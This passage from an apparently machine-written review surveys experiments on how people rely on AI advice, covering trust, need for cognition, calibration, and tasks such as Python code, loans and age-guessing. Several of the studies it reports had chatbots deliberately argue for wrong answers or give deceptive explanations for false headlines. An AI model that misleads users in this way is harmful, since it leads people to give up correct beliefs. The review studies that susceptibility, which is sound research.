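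In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students learned the right answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 students had the same conversations without this feedback. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. About half of them saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct according to the AI. In Experiment 4, 263 adults recruited online discussed the questions either with GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, or with another participant, and all got feedback.

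The table shows how often people switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation, according to its record in the first four.

| Experiment and advisor | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: chatbot, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
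| 3: bare hint, feedback | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: bare hint, no feedback | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: chatbot, feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human advisor, feedback | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The rates in Experiment 3 are lower because participants were harder to persuade on its final question. In Experiments 1 and 2, the researchers chose a question on which the participant had little confidence (21% to 23% on average). In Experiment 3, they chose the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Every switch in Experiment 3 was therefore overreliance in the strict sense, because the participant gave up a right answer for a wrong one. In the other experiments, the advisor was right in about half of the final conversations.

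### What feedback changed

The result of Experiment 2 would be weak evidence on its own. About 90% of people switched in every group, so a good record could hardly have raised the rate further, and the groups had only 35 to 50 people each. Experiment 3 is more convincing because its rates were far below 100%. Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot changed slightly more minds than the always-right one, though the difference could easily be due to chance. With feedback, the always-right chatbot was about three times as persuasive.

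People without feedback caught some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the chatbot disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But they relied on the always-wrong chatbot just as much in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

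Jones and colleagues also conclude that trust in chatbots "starts high and is lost rather than gained." Reliance certainly started high. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 changed the minds of 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, while human advisors changed 50%. But trust may not be the reason. In the early rounds of Experiment 3, bare hints from an AI changed people's answers only 25% to 32% of the time without feedback. If people had simply trusted AI, the hints should have worked better, so much of the chatbot's early success probably came from its arguments. (The instructions did call the source of the hints "an experimental AI assistant", which may have put people off.)

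Reliance could also grow. In Experiment 3, feedback confirming that the chatbot had always been right raised switching from 38% to 67%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance with groups of about 50 people. In Experiment 4, the planned comparison showed no reliable increase over the first conversation, but it was unfair because the advisor was right more often in the first conversations than in the last. A fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned, showed a rise from 74% to 90% for the chatbot with a perfect record.

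The people who gave up a right answer to the always-right chatbot had good reason to defer to it. They had just learned that two of their own most confident answers were wrong, while the chatbot had been right four times out of four. Across all the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### Human advisors

A good record hardly helped the human advisors, who persuaded 51% of people after four right answers and 45% after a mixed record. Many of them didn't understand the answers they had to defend. When they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. One claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity." Jones and colleagues think explanations like this may have kept the human advisors from getting credit for being right.

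The human advisors may also have been easier to judge. When participants disagreed with their advisor in the final conversation, they switched to a human's answer 65% of the time if it was right and 33% if it was wrong, which gives a d' of about 0.8. For GPT-5, the rates were 78% and 63%, which gives a d' of about 0.4. The difference between humans and the chatbot was not statistically significant.

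### Low ratings, high reliance

At the end of Experiment 1, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the chatbot's recommendations in a real situation. The always-wrong chatbot averaged 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one. Yet 61% of the people in the always-wrong group had just switched to its answer.

Participants' reliance on the chatbot, which is behaviour, did not match their trust in it, which is an attitude. But the gap is smaller than it looks from the two numbers. Participants rated their trust after learning the answer to the fifth question, so some may have lost trust only then. They had also been unsure about that question. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance, although no group answered again without advice to check this. The 61% is not an error rate, because the chatbot was right in about half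 of these conversations. Still, people who had no idea of the answer and had just seen the chatbot fail four times had good reason to do the opposite of what it recommended.

A weaker version of the gap appeared without feedback. In Experiment 2, people thought the always-wrong chatbot had made more errors than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. Participants were also unsure why the chatbot was wrong, and in Experiment 1 the always-wrong group thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

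This is compatible with Shaw and Nave's finding that people with more trust in AI followed more wrong answers. In Experiment 1, people followed the lowest-rated chatbot least. But a low score on a trust questionnaire doesn't mean that someone will reject bad advice. An employer who used a questionnaire to pick the most sceptical reviewers might get people who criticise the AI but still follow it.

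### Unpaid students and a persistent chatbot

All participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university, and nobody in any of the four experiments earned more for a right answer. The chatbot was instructed to persuade people, unlike an AI that makes ordinary errors. In the final conversations, it shifted people's confidence by an average of 19 to 82 percentage points, depending on the group, while similar studies typically find shifts of 5 to 15 points.

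Even so, the chatbot conceded in 11% of the conversations where it was defending a wrong answer to someone who disagreed, so some of the people who kept a right answer had help from the chatbot. An ordinary chatbot, not instructed to argue for wrong answers, might back down more often when challenged. Asking it questions would then protect users better than it did here.

Chatbots can persuade people to choose wrong answers even when those people are paid for accuracy. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a ten-question quiz and rewarded right answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, argued for the right or the wrong option at random. Quiz takers chose the wrong option 46% of the time when Claude argued for it, and 35% when a human persuader did. People working alone got about 30%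 wrong, so Claude caused roughly a third of the errors people made when it argued for the wrong option.

In that study, people followed Claude's wrong advice less often as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, with no reliable drop in how often they followed its right advice. Liu and colleagues think people learned from questions they could answer themselves. Once a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude arguing for a wrong one, they followed its later arguments 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same comparison for human persuaders showed no difference, which makes it less likely that these people were just harder to persuade in the first place.

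This seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues' finding that people don't learn without feedback. The difference in questions may explain it, because users can learn to be careful from an AI's errors only if they recognise them. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers knew about 70% of the answers, so they could often tell when Claude was wrong. Jones and colleagues' participants scored no better than chance, and even their confident answers were often wrong.

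### Confidence and need for cognition

Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when their first answer was correct. In that group, the chatbots persuaded an estimated 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people whose first answer was wrong, the figures were 83% and 77%. The discrimination measure d', which here reflects how well people changed wrong answers while keeping right ones, rises from almost zero at 50% confidence to about 0.5 at 90%. Confident people who were wrong still accepted most corrections, so the resistance of confident people wasn't just stubbornness.

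Better calibration should therefore help, but Jones and colleagues did not test whether better-calibrated people resisted wrong answers more. Their result is about people's confidence in particular answers.

The researchers measured personality with a questionnaire of ten scales, each with three items, meant to predict how easily someone is persuaded. Testing ten scales gives up to a 40% chance that at least one will seem to predict persuasion by luck alone, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only one result remained significant. People one standard deviation higher in need for cognition moved 3.6 points less in confidence. They were also about 3.9 percentage points less likely to switch to the advisor's answer, but that result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

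If about 70% of people switch, a 3.9-point difference corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.8. This is close to Shaw and Nave's estimates of 0.74 and 0.84 in their first two studies for following advice after asking for it. Neither of their estimates was statistically significant, but three similar results from different samples make a small effect more believable. Their pooled analysis gave a much stronger figure, but it counted only overrides in which the person also solved the puzzle.

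Jones and colleagues suggest that people low in need for cognition were less willing to work through long, dense counterarguments. But their analysis, like Shaw and Nave's in Study 2, combined right and wrong advice, so the result may reflect a general reluctance to follow advice.

Cognitive reflection, a related trait, did not reliably protect people from an AI's false verdicts in a study of news headlines. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had 589 people judge whether headlines were true, see an AI's verdict, and judge again. Half of the verdicts were false, and some people also saw an explanation for each verdict. False explanations made people believe false headlines more than false verdicts alone did. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more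 convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that people who did better on three puzzles from an extended Cognitive Reflection Test were not reliably better at resisting false verdicts, with or without explanations. Three puzzles are a crude test, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

### Self-rated expertise

Jones and colleagues asked students how much they had studied physics, logic and probability. Those who had studied a subject more answered its questions more confidently and accurately, but the chatbot persuaded them as often as it persuaded the others. On probability questions, they were, if anything, slightly easier to persuade. Jones and colleagues conclude that a willingness to think carefully may be more useful than expertise.

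The data support only weak conclusions about expertise. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and each additional unit of study raised the odds of a right answer by about 7%, or less than two percentage points for someone who gets half right. Because this measure barely predicts which students know the answers, it can't be expected to predict which students will defend them. The results do show that a student's own account of their background is a poor guide to whether a chatbot can mislead them.

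In the headline study, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic seemed more likely to believe a false headline when the AI explained why it was "true" (p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the reason. But participants rated their knowledge after reading the AI's verdict, so a convincing false explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable. The analysis also treated each person's 20 ratings as independent, which makes results look more certain than they are.

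Formal education helped slightly in a much larger set of experiments. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. They measured persuasion as the gap in belief (on a scale of 0 to 100) between people who heard the case for a theory and those who heard the case against it. The gap was 1.6 points smaller for each standard deviation of education. It was about 39 points in the most persuadable quarter of participants and 17.5 in the least persuadable quarter.

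### Trust and experience with AI

In the same experiments, trust in AI was the strongest predictor among the personal characteristics, ahead of education. Each standard deviation of trust widened the gap by 5.4 points. The researchers asked about trust before and after the conversation. If they used the first rating, as is usual in this kind of analysis, the conversation can't have caused the link. That possibility was the main weakness of the Wharton data.

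More trusting people shifted their beliefs further toward the chatbot's position, whether it promoted a conspiracy theory or debunked one. Reducing trust in general might therefore make people harder to mislead but also harder to correct.

Being misled can also raise trust. In the first of these experiments, trust in AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale after people heard the chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory and before they learned that it was misleading them. Being misled may also have raised trust in the Wharton experiments.

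Frequent AI users were harder to persuade, with a gap 4.2 points smaller. This may be because they have seen more AI errors, or they may differ from other users in other ways. Costello and colleagues didn't test the reason.

The evidence on trust is mixed. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that neither trust in AI nor knowledge of how it works predicted how much an AI persuaded people, though its tests weren't limited to false claims. In Danry and colleagues' headline study, people who trusted the AI more moved further towards its false verdicts, and adding an explanation did not reliably change that link. Danry and colleagues conclude that trust does not necessarily protect people from false explanations, but their figures suggest that trust makes people easier to mislead.

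## Experiments with displayed advice on coding, lending and factual questions

People often see AI advice they didn't ask for, such as the summaries that most search engines now place above their results. Several researchers have imitated this by displaying a suggestion beside everyday tasks such as reading code or judging a loan application, rather than trick puzzles. People who trusted AI more still tended to accept more of its errors, even when the researchers had asked about their attitudes a week before the task. Need for cognition was a much weaker predictor than in the Wharton experiments.

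### Trust and wrong answers about code

In *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026) showed 432 computing students at the University of Florida 14 short pieces of Python code and asked what each would output. A chatbot's recommendation and reasoning appeared beside every problem, and students could ask it follow-up questions. Six of the recommendations contained a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong loop condition.

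Students followed 86% of the wrong recommendations and almost 98% of the right ones. Those rates give a d' of about 0.9 and a c of about −1.5, so students had some ability to tell right advice from wrong but a very strong tendency to accept both. Pitts and colleagues also scored each student on "appropriate reliance", the percentage of problems on which the student followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. The average was 62%, while a student who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57%.

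Students who trusted the chatbot more had lower scores (a correlation of −0.42). On average, scores were 3.7 points lower for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale, but the fitted curve flattens, from a drop of about 5 points per point of trust around a rating of 3 to only about 1 near the top of the scale. It never turns upwards, so there was no sign of an ideal middle level of trust. The flattening may just reflect the scoring, because a student who already accepts everything gets 57% and can't do worse by trusting more.

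Pitts and colleagues suggest that trusting students were worse at distinguishing right advice from wrong, but greater willingness to accept advice could also lower their scores, even if they distinguished the two equally well. For example, if a student with the average d' of 0.9 lowers their threshold for accepting advice by half a standard deviation, they follow 94% of wrong recommendations and 99% of right ones, and their score falls from 62% to 59%. Raising the threshold by the same amount instead increases their score to 65%.

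As in the Wharton experiments, the students rated their trust after the task, so low trust may be a result of spotting errors rather than a cause.

### Attitudes measured a week earlier

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made in earlier work. They scored answers for the last seven of the ten tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

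A week earlier, 1,230 of these people had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation, in what looked like an unrelated survey. The more sceptical half missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The link between attitudes and accuracy remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Sceptics may still have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, such as reasoning ability.

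The sceptics' higher accuracy depends on how often the AI was wrong. Someone who rejected all seven figures would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted them all 43%, so a general reluctance to accept advice improved accuracy. It might not have done so with a much more accurate AI.

Participants caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. On one table, the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

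### Looking up the answer

Beck and colleagues' task showed the evidence on the screen, but people checking answers to factual questions often have to look for it elsewhere. *The Decision to Verify* tested whether 199 people would do so when answering six multiple-choice questions, such as which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

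Some people checked every answer and others checked none. How much they checked was related more to their existing views of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, than to the answers themselves. People who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. But participants earned ten pence per question whether they got it right or not, so those who skipped the checking lost no money.

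Participants who consulted another AI were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. A second AI can also reinforce a mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams saw answers from two AIs. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer in more than 10% of cases, compared with 1.7% overall.

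### Need for cognition in coding and lending

Among the programming students, appropriate reliance had almost no correlation with need for cognition (0.04), AI literacy (0.03) or students' ratings of their own programming knowledge (−0.04). AI literacy here means how well students thought they understood AI and its limits.

Need for cognition and AI literacy seemed to alter the link between trust and scores. Among students whose trust was one standard deviation below average, each additional standard deviation of need for cognition was associated with a score about 1.5 points higher, and each additional standard deviation of AI literacy with a score about 2 points higher. Among students with high trust, both advantages disappeared. Pitts and colleagues suggest that even reflective students may stop checking once they trust the system.

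These effects are small. A gain of 1.5 points is about a fifth of one problem out of 14. The researchers tested four traits, and neither result (p = 0.014 for AI literacy and 0.040 for need for cognition) would remain significant after a standard correction for four tests. The effects may also be small because no trait can make much difference among students who accept nearly everything.

Loan decisions gave a similar result. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, after practice on eight others with feedback. Most participants had help from a real prediction model. The researchers included three applications that the model had got wrong, rather than planting errors. They told participants that the model was 83% accurate, which was true of its test data but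 not of these eight cases. Participants earned 12 pence for each correct decision.

The researchers measured need for cognition with six questions and split participants at the median into high and low halves. Among the 192 who saw explanations of the AI's predictions, the two halves were about equally accurate (p = 0.78). The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.85 to 1.25. For someone who gets 60% of decisions right, that allows a difference of four or five percentage points, so the experiment rules out a large advantage for either half but not a modest one.

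Thinking harder may not have helped participants much with these errors. Prediction models tend to fail on applicants who look like good risks but aren't, or the reverse, and two of this model's three mistakes were confident predictions. Most participants had little experience of lending, so even a careful one could study the details and reach the same wrong answer.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, later combined part of the loan data with data from a similar hiring task. They looked at 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. When explanations covered the individual case rather than more general rules, people low in need for cognition were less likely to copy the error, while people high in it were more likely to. Perhaps the second group engaged with the explanation and found it convincing. But the evidence is weak (p = 0.041), and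 because the analysis reuses loan data, it isn't an independent check on the earlier result.

### People who pass decisions to others

Some people habitually avoid making decisions. Psychologists call this buckpassing and measure it with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether buckpassers also hand decisions to AI. In the study, 810 volunteers from 69 countries judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. They could click to see ChatGPT's verdict and click again for its explanation. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong, some because ChatGPT had made a mistake and the others because the researchers had reversed its verdict.

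People with high buckpassing scores looked at the verdict for 33% of statements, compared with 25% for people with low scores. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, self-rated knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, the link narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). People who opened an explanation spent an average of 14 seconds on it, and about 0.4 seconds less for each additional point on the 12-point buckpassing scale. Those who scored high on vigilance, a habit of gathering information before deciding, spent slightly longer.

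Buckpassers also reported relying on the AI more. Among high scorers, 20% said they relied on it most or all of the time, compared with 12% of low scorers. Mei and colleagues conclude that buckpassers are more susceptible to misinformation from AI, but they did not measure how often anyone followed a wrong verdict. People who looked at more verdicts would report more reliance even if they judged each one carefully.

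Accuracy averaged 70% and did not differ by decision style, but the experiment was very unlikely to detect a difference. Copying the AI's verdicts gave 60% accuracy. Even if buckpassers had copied the AI's verdict on the extra 8% of statements they looked up, and would otherwise have got 70% of those right, their accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

Before the task, participants said how often they thought chatbots give correct information. Here too, those with a high opinion of AI were more likely to look at a verdict, with odds about 29% higher.

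### Confidence before and after taking advice

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured separately whether people asked for AI advice and how much they relied on it. In their first study, 200 Americans planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before planning each event, they rated how confident they were in their own ability to plan it and in AI's. They could then request a plan written by GPT-4 and use as much of it as they liked. The best plan for each event won $10.

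People requested advice for 81% of events. They did so more often when they were confident in the AI (an odds ratio of about 5 per standard deviation) and less often when they were confident in themselves (about 0.2). Both kinds of confidence also weakly predicted how closely the final plan resembled the AI's. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity was 0.02 higher for each standard deviation of confidence in the AI and 0.03 lower for each standard deviation of self-confidence.

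At the end, participants rated AI more generally, such as how accurate and helpful it is and how comfortable they felt relying on it. None of these ratings reliably predicted how much of the advice they had used. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that reliance depends on a person's impression of the particular advice. That seems plausible, since someone may think well of AI in general and still see that its plan for a dinner party is poor. But the result isn't strong evidence that general attitudes are irrelevant, because the ratings overlapped and there were only 200 participants.

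The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each AI plan. The step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who took advice and 30% of those by people who declined it, and confidence made no difference. People who took advice otherwise wrote fuller plans, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer compared with 27%. An omission gives users no false statement to doubt. To notice it, they have to think about what the plan should contain, and a long, sensible plan may discourage that.

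In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Receiving advice raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. This result supports the objection to measuring trust after a task, which is when Pitts and colleagues measured it.

### Labelling advice as AI-generated

Questionnaires can show that trusting people follow more advice, but researchers have to change people's belief in AI to find out whether it causes this. In the closest test, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024, *Trust and reliance on AI*) found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often cost them money and also harmed others.

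The same three researchers had outlined the design in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023). A player can keep a sum of money or hand all of it to a partner, in which case it triples. The partner then keeps everything or returns half. The player therefore gains 50% if the partner shares and loses everything otherwise, so handing the money over is profitable on average only with partners who share more than two-thirds of the time. In one round, the player gets a recommendation based on the new partner's past decisions, labeled as coming from either an expert or an AI. Another group sees only the partner's record, which shows how people decide without advice.

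This is better evidence of causation than any of the correlations with trust. But it shows only the average effect of a label, and doesn't show that people with more trust respond to the label more strongly. "Overreliance" also has a different meaning here. Nobody knows in advance what the partner will do, so the researchers count advice as suspect when it contradicts both the record and the player's intuition, though such advice can turn out to be right.

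The effect probably depends on the setting. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes two studies in which people preferred human experts' advice to AI's, more strongly in health care than in finance. The outline of the label experiment cites research in which changing only how a human and an algorithm were described reversed people's readiness to follow the algorithm.

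Expectations about AI seem to do the most harm when users can't tell how good a system is. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya and Dugar, 2024) found that participants in a lie-detection experiment relied too much on poor AI advisors whose quality they did not know, partly because of their expectations about AI.

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because researchers measure different outcomes. Looking at advice, agreeing with it and being accurate are separate, and a trait can affect one without affecting the others. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that agreement alone does not show how advice changed behaviour. When a chatbot's code is right, a student who copies it and a student who works out the same answer alone both count as agreeing with it.

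The studies also measured users' traits crudely. Jones and colleagues used three questions to measure need for cognition, Pitts and colleagues used five, and Cau and Spano used six. People may answer by comparing themselves with those around them, so a computing student who feels average among classmates might enjoy hard problems much more than most adults do. Students on the same kind of course probably differ less from each other than members of the general public do, which would weaken any correlation.

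Results from related questionnaires don't always agree either. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in plans and drafts written by an AI. Those who scored higher on the AOT scale were less accurate (odds ratio 0.72). AOT usually stands for actively open-minded thinking, and the scale normally measures willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. This is a guess, but such people might also give an AI's draft too much credit.

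Most of these experiments were too small to find modest effects. Researchers need about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. Colombatto and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a correlation of 0.2, and Cau and Spano chose theirs to detect a medium-sized effect.

Some programming students, however, were much more resistant to wrong recommendations than others, and luck and small samples don't fully explain the difference. If every student had had the same 86% chance of following each wrong recommendation, their individual rates would have had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, but the actual figure was 25.5. Need for cognition, AI literacy and self-rated programming knowledge did not predict which students were more resistant. A test of reasoning might have done better, since fluid intelligence was a strong predictor in the Wharton experiments,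 but none of these researchers reports giving one.

The type of error should matter too, because people can catch a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle by thinking carefully but can't work out which animal has killed the most people that way. This may be why people high in need for cognition did better in an earlier nutrition experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues but not with loans. Cau and Spano suspect that the trait matters less as tasks get harder. They note that Vasconcelos and colleagues found no evidence in their maze experiment that need for cognition changed how explanations affected overreliance, perhaps because the hard mazes led most people to rely on the AI anyway.

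This explanation doesn't fit the Python problems, because a student could find every error by working through the code. A better explanation may be that the advice was already on the screen. In the first Wharton study, people high in need for cognition avoided wrong answers mostly by not asking the AI. The programming students could not do this, because they were shown the chatbot's answer even if they preferred to work alone.

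## Experiments on skill and self-knowledge: who gains from working with AI

Pitts and colleagues scored programming students on how well they handled a chatbot's right and wrong advice. Economists instead usually measure how much more accurate people are with AI than without it. By that measure, people who are worse at a task often benefit most, although they are no better at catching the AI's errors. People who judge their own ability accurately may also gain more than equally skilled people who don't. The evidence for this is fairly good for members of the public judging photographs but much weaker for radiologists.

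### Why weaker performers can gain more

A person's total gain from AI is

gain = p·g − (1 − p)·l

where p is again the AI's accuracy, g is how much the person's accuracy rises on questions the AI gets right, and l is how much it falls on questions the AI gets wrong. Experiments on resisting planted errors are mostly about l, but when the AI is usually right, the gain depends more on g.

Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Working alone, Clara gets 50 right and Dev gets 80. With the AI, Clara copies every answer and scores 80, so she gains 30 points without catching any errors. Dev corrects 10 of the AI's 20 errors and changes two of its right answers to wrong ones, so he scores 88. He gains only 8 points because he could already answer most of the questions himself. Clara gains more, even though Dev catches more errors and has the higher final score.

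*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a randomised experiment that gave some participants an AI assistant. Part of the task was to find the root cause of a problem. Among less educated people, 49.5% found it without the assistant and 84.1% with it. Among more educated people, the figures were 64.7% and 88.1%. The less educated group gained 11 percentage points more but was still slightly less likely to find the cause. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), 15 of the 16 weakest performers improved with an AI's help, though as a group they remained less accurate than the AI.

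### Guessing ages from photographs

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC’s of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested whether self-knowledge matters as well as skill. *Management Science* published the final version in 2026.

The researchers recruited 732 US residents online and showed each of them 160 photographs of faces. Half of the faces belonged to people aged 16 to 19 and half to people aged 23 to 26. Participants used a slider to give the probability that each person was over 21. Their chance of a $5 bonus depended on one randomly chosen answer, and they got no feedback during the task. The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's estimate of the same probability on half of the photographs, while the other 239 always worked alone. Those with the AI knew it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

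The AI was a real image-recognition model, and the researchers planted no errors, but they chose the photographs so that the AI's stated probabilities would roughly match how often it was right. The AI correctly judged whether people were over or under 21 about 76% of the time.

Ability here means the share of photographs that a person judged correctly without the AI. Confidence is the probability they gave to whichever answer they favoured, so someone who put the chance of "over 21" at 20% was 80% confident in "under 21". The measure of calibration is

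calibration = −|average confidence − ability|

A perfect score is 0, and the minus sign makes higher scores better.

Imagine Emma and Frank each judge 65% of photographs correctly. Emma is 65% confident every time, so her calibration is 0. Frank is 85% confident every time, so his is −0.20. Both think a person in a photograph is under 21. The AI then puts the chance that the person is over 21 at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1.

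If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, Emma and Frank can combine its opinion with their own by multiplying the odds. Emma's odds for "over 21" are 35 to 65, or 0.54. Multiplying by 3 gives about 1.6, a probability of 62%, so she switches to the AI's answer. Frank's odds are 15 to 85, which gives 0.53 after multiplying, a probability of 35%, so he keeps his answer. They are equally able and reason in the same way, but the AI is right in 62% of such disagreements, so Emma gets 62% of these photographs right and Frank gets 38%.

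The real figures are close to this. Judging by how people did alone, the AI was right in about 64% of the cases where a typical participant would have disagreed with it.

The formula also penalises underconfidence, but few participants showed it. Almost 80% of people working alone were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

### What ability and calibration predicted

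The AI raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. The gain was 2.2 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of ability and 1.4 points larger for each additional standard deviation of calibration. The table applies the researchers' estimates to people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

| Ability and calibration | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Gain |
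|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability, well calibrated | 62.2% | 71.9% | 9.7 |
| Low ability, badly calibrated | 61.8% | 68.8% | 7.0 |
| High ability, well calibrated | 70.1% | 75.5% | 5.4 |
| High ability, badly calibrated | 69.8% | 72.4% | 2.7 |

Calibration made almost no difference to how well people did alone. But with the AI, well-calibrated people of low ability did nearly as well as badly calibrated people of high ability.

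In Caplin and colleagues' main analysis, gains from AI were more strongly linked to ability than to self-awareness. *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI* (2026), a statement from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, is therefore too strong when it says that self-awareness "determines" who benefits most. However, the two links were about equal when Caplin and colleagues measured both traits differently.

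Participants also took a 14-question test of fluid intelligence. Those with higher scores gained slightly less from the AI, but this link disappeared when the researchers accounted for luck in the measurement of ability. In the Wharton experiments, people with high fluid intelligence rejected more wrong answers, but in this study they did not gain more from the AI than others did.

### Most of the benefit came from deferring

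Caplin and colleagues also separated the photographs that the AI got right from those it got wrong. The estimates below are for people whose ability was one standard deviation below or above average and whose confidence relative to their accuracy was average.

| Ability | AI right: alone | AI right: with AI | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 66% | 82% | 50% | 34% |
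| High | 74% | 85% | 56% | 37% |

The less able group did slightly worse when the AI was wrong, though that difference could be due to chance. They gained more overall because correct advice helped them by 16 points, compared with 11 for the more able group, and the AI was right roughly three times as often as it was wrong.

On photographs where the AI was right, more confident people gained less from it, by 2.5 points for each standard deviation of overconfidence. Where it was wrong, they seemed to lose less, by 1.9 points, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Since most participants were overconfident, better-calibrated people were usually less confident than others of the same ability. They therefore seem to have gained through less underreliance, giving up more of their own wrong answers, rather than by catching more of the AI's.

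That was a good strategy with this AI, which was more accurate than about 94% of the people working alone. Someone who copied all of its answers would have scored about 76%, higher than any of the four groups in the first table. Of the people who had the AI, 68% did worse than they would have by copying it. With an AI that was wrong half the time, like the Wharton chatbot, the two effects of confidence would nearly cancel out if they stayed the same size.

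The researchers randomly assigned access to the AI but could not randomly assign calibration, so some other trait may explain the link. Calibration might reflect ability that the ability score misses, but then it should also have predicted accuracy among people without the AI, and it didn't. Differences in how participants use the slider are harder to rule out. A participant who clicks near the ends of the scale because it is quick will look overconfident and may also pay little attention to the AI's estimate.

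### What perfect calibration would do to inequality

AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker participants. Caplin and colleagues measured this gap with the interquartile range, the difference between the person a quarter of the way up the ranking and the one three-quarters of the way up. In their model, the gap was 5.84 percentage points without AI and 3.86 with it, a fall of 34%. They then calculated the gap if everyone's average confidence exactly matched their accuracy. It hardly changed without AI, but with AI it shrank to 2.30 points, 61% below the level without AI and nearly double the original reduction.

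The effect is so large because less able participants also tended to be worse calibrated. They had the most to gain from the AI, but they trusted their own guesses too much to benefit fully.

This is a calculation, not an experimental result, because nobody's calibration changed. It assumes that a person who became better calibrated would use the AI as an already better-calibrated person does. It also extends the estimated straight line to perfect calibration, which few people have. Researchers have had some success in training calibration. In one recent approach, described in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices practised with a cautious AI's probabilities. But better calibration after training would not by itself show that people had become better at using AI.

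### How luck can look like a gain from AI

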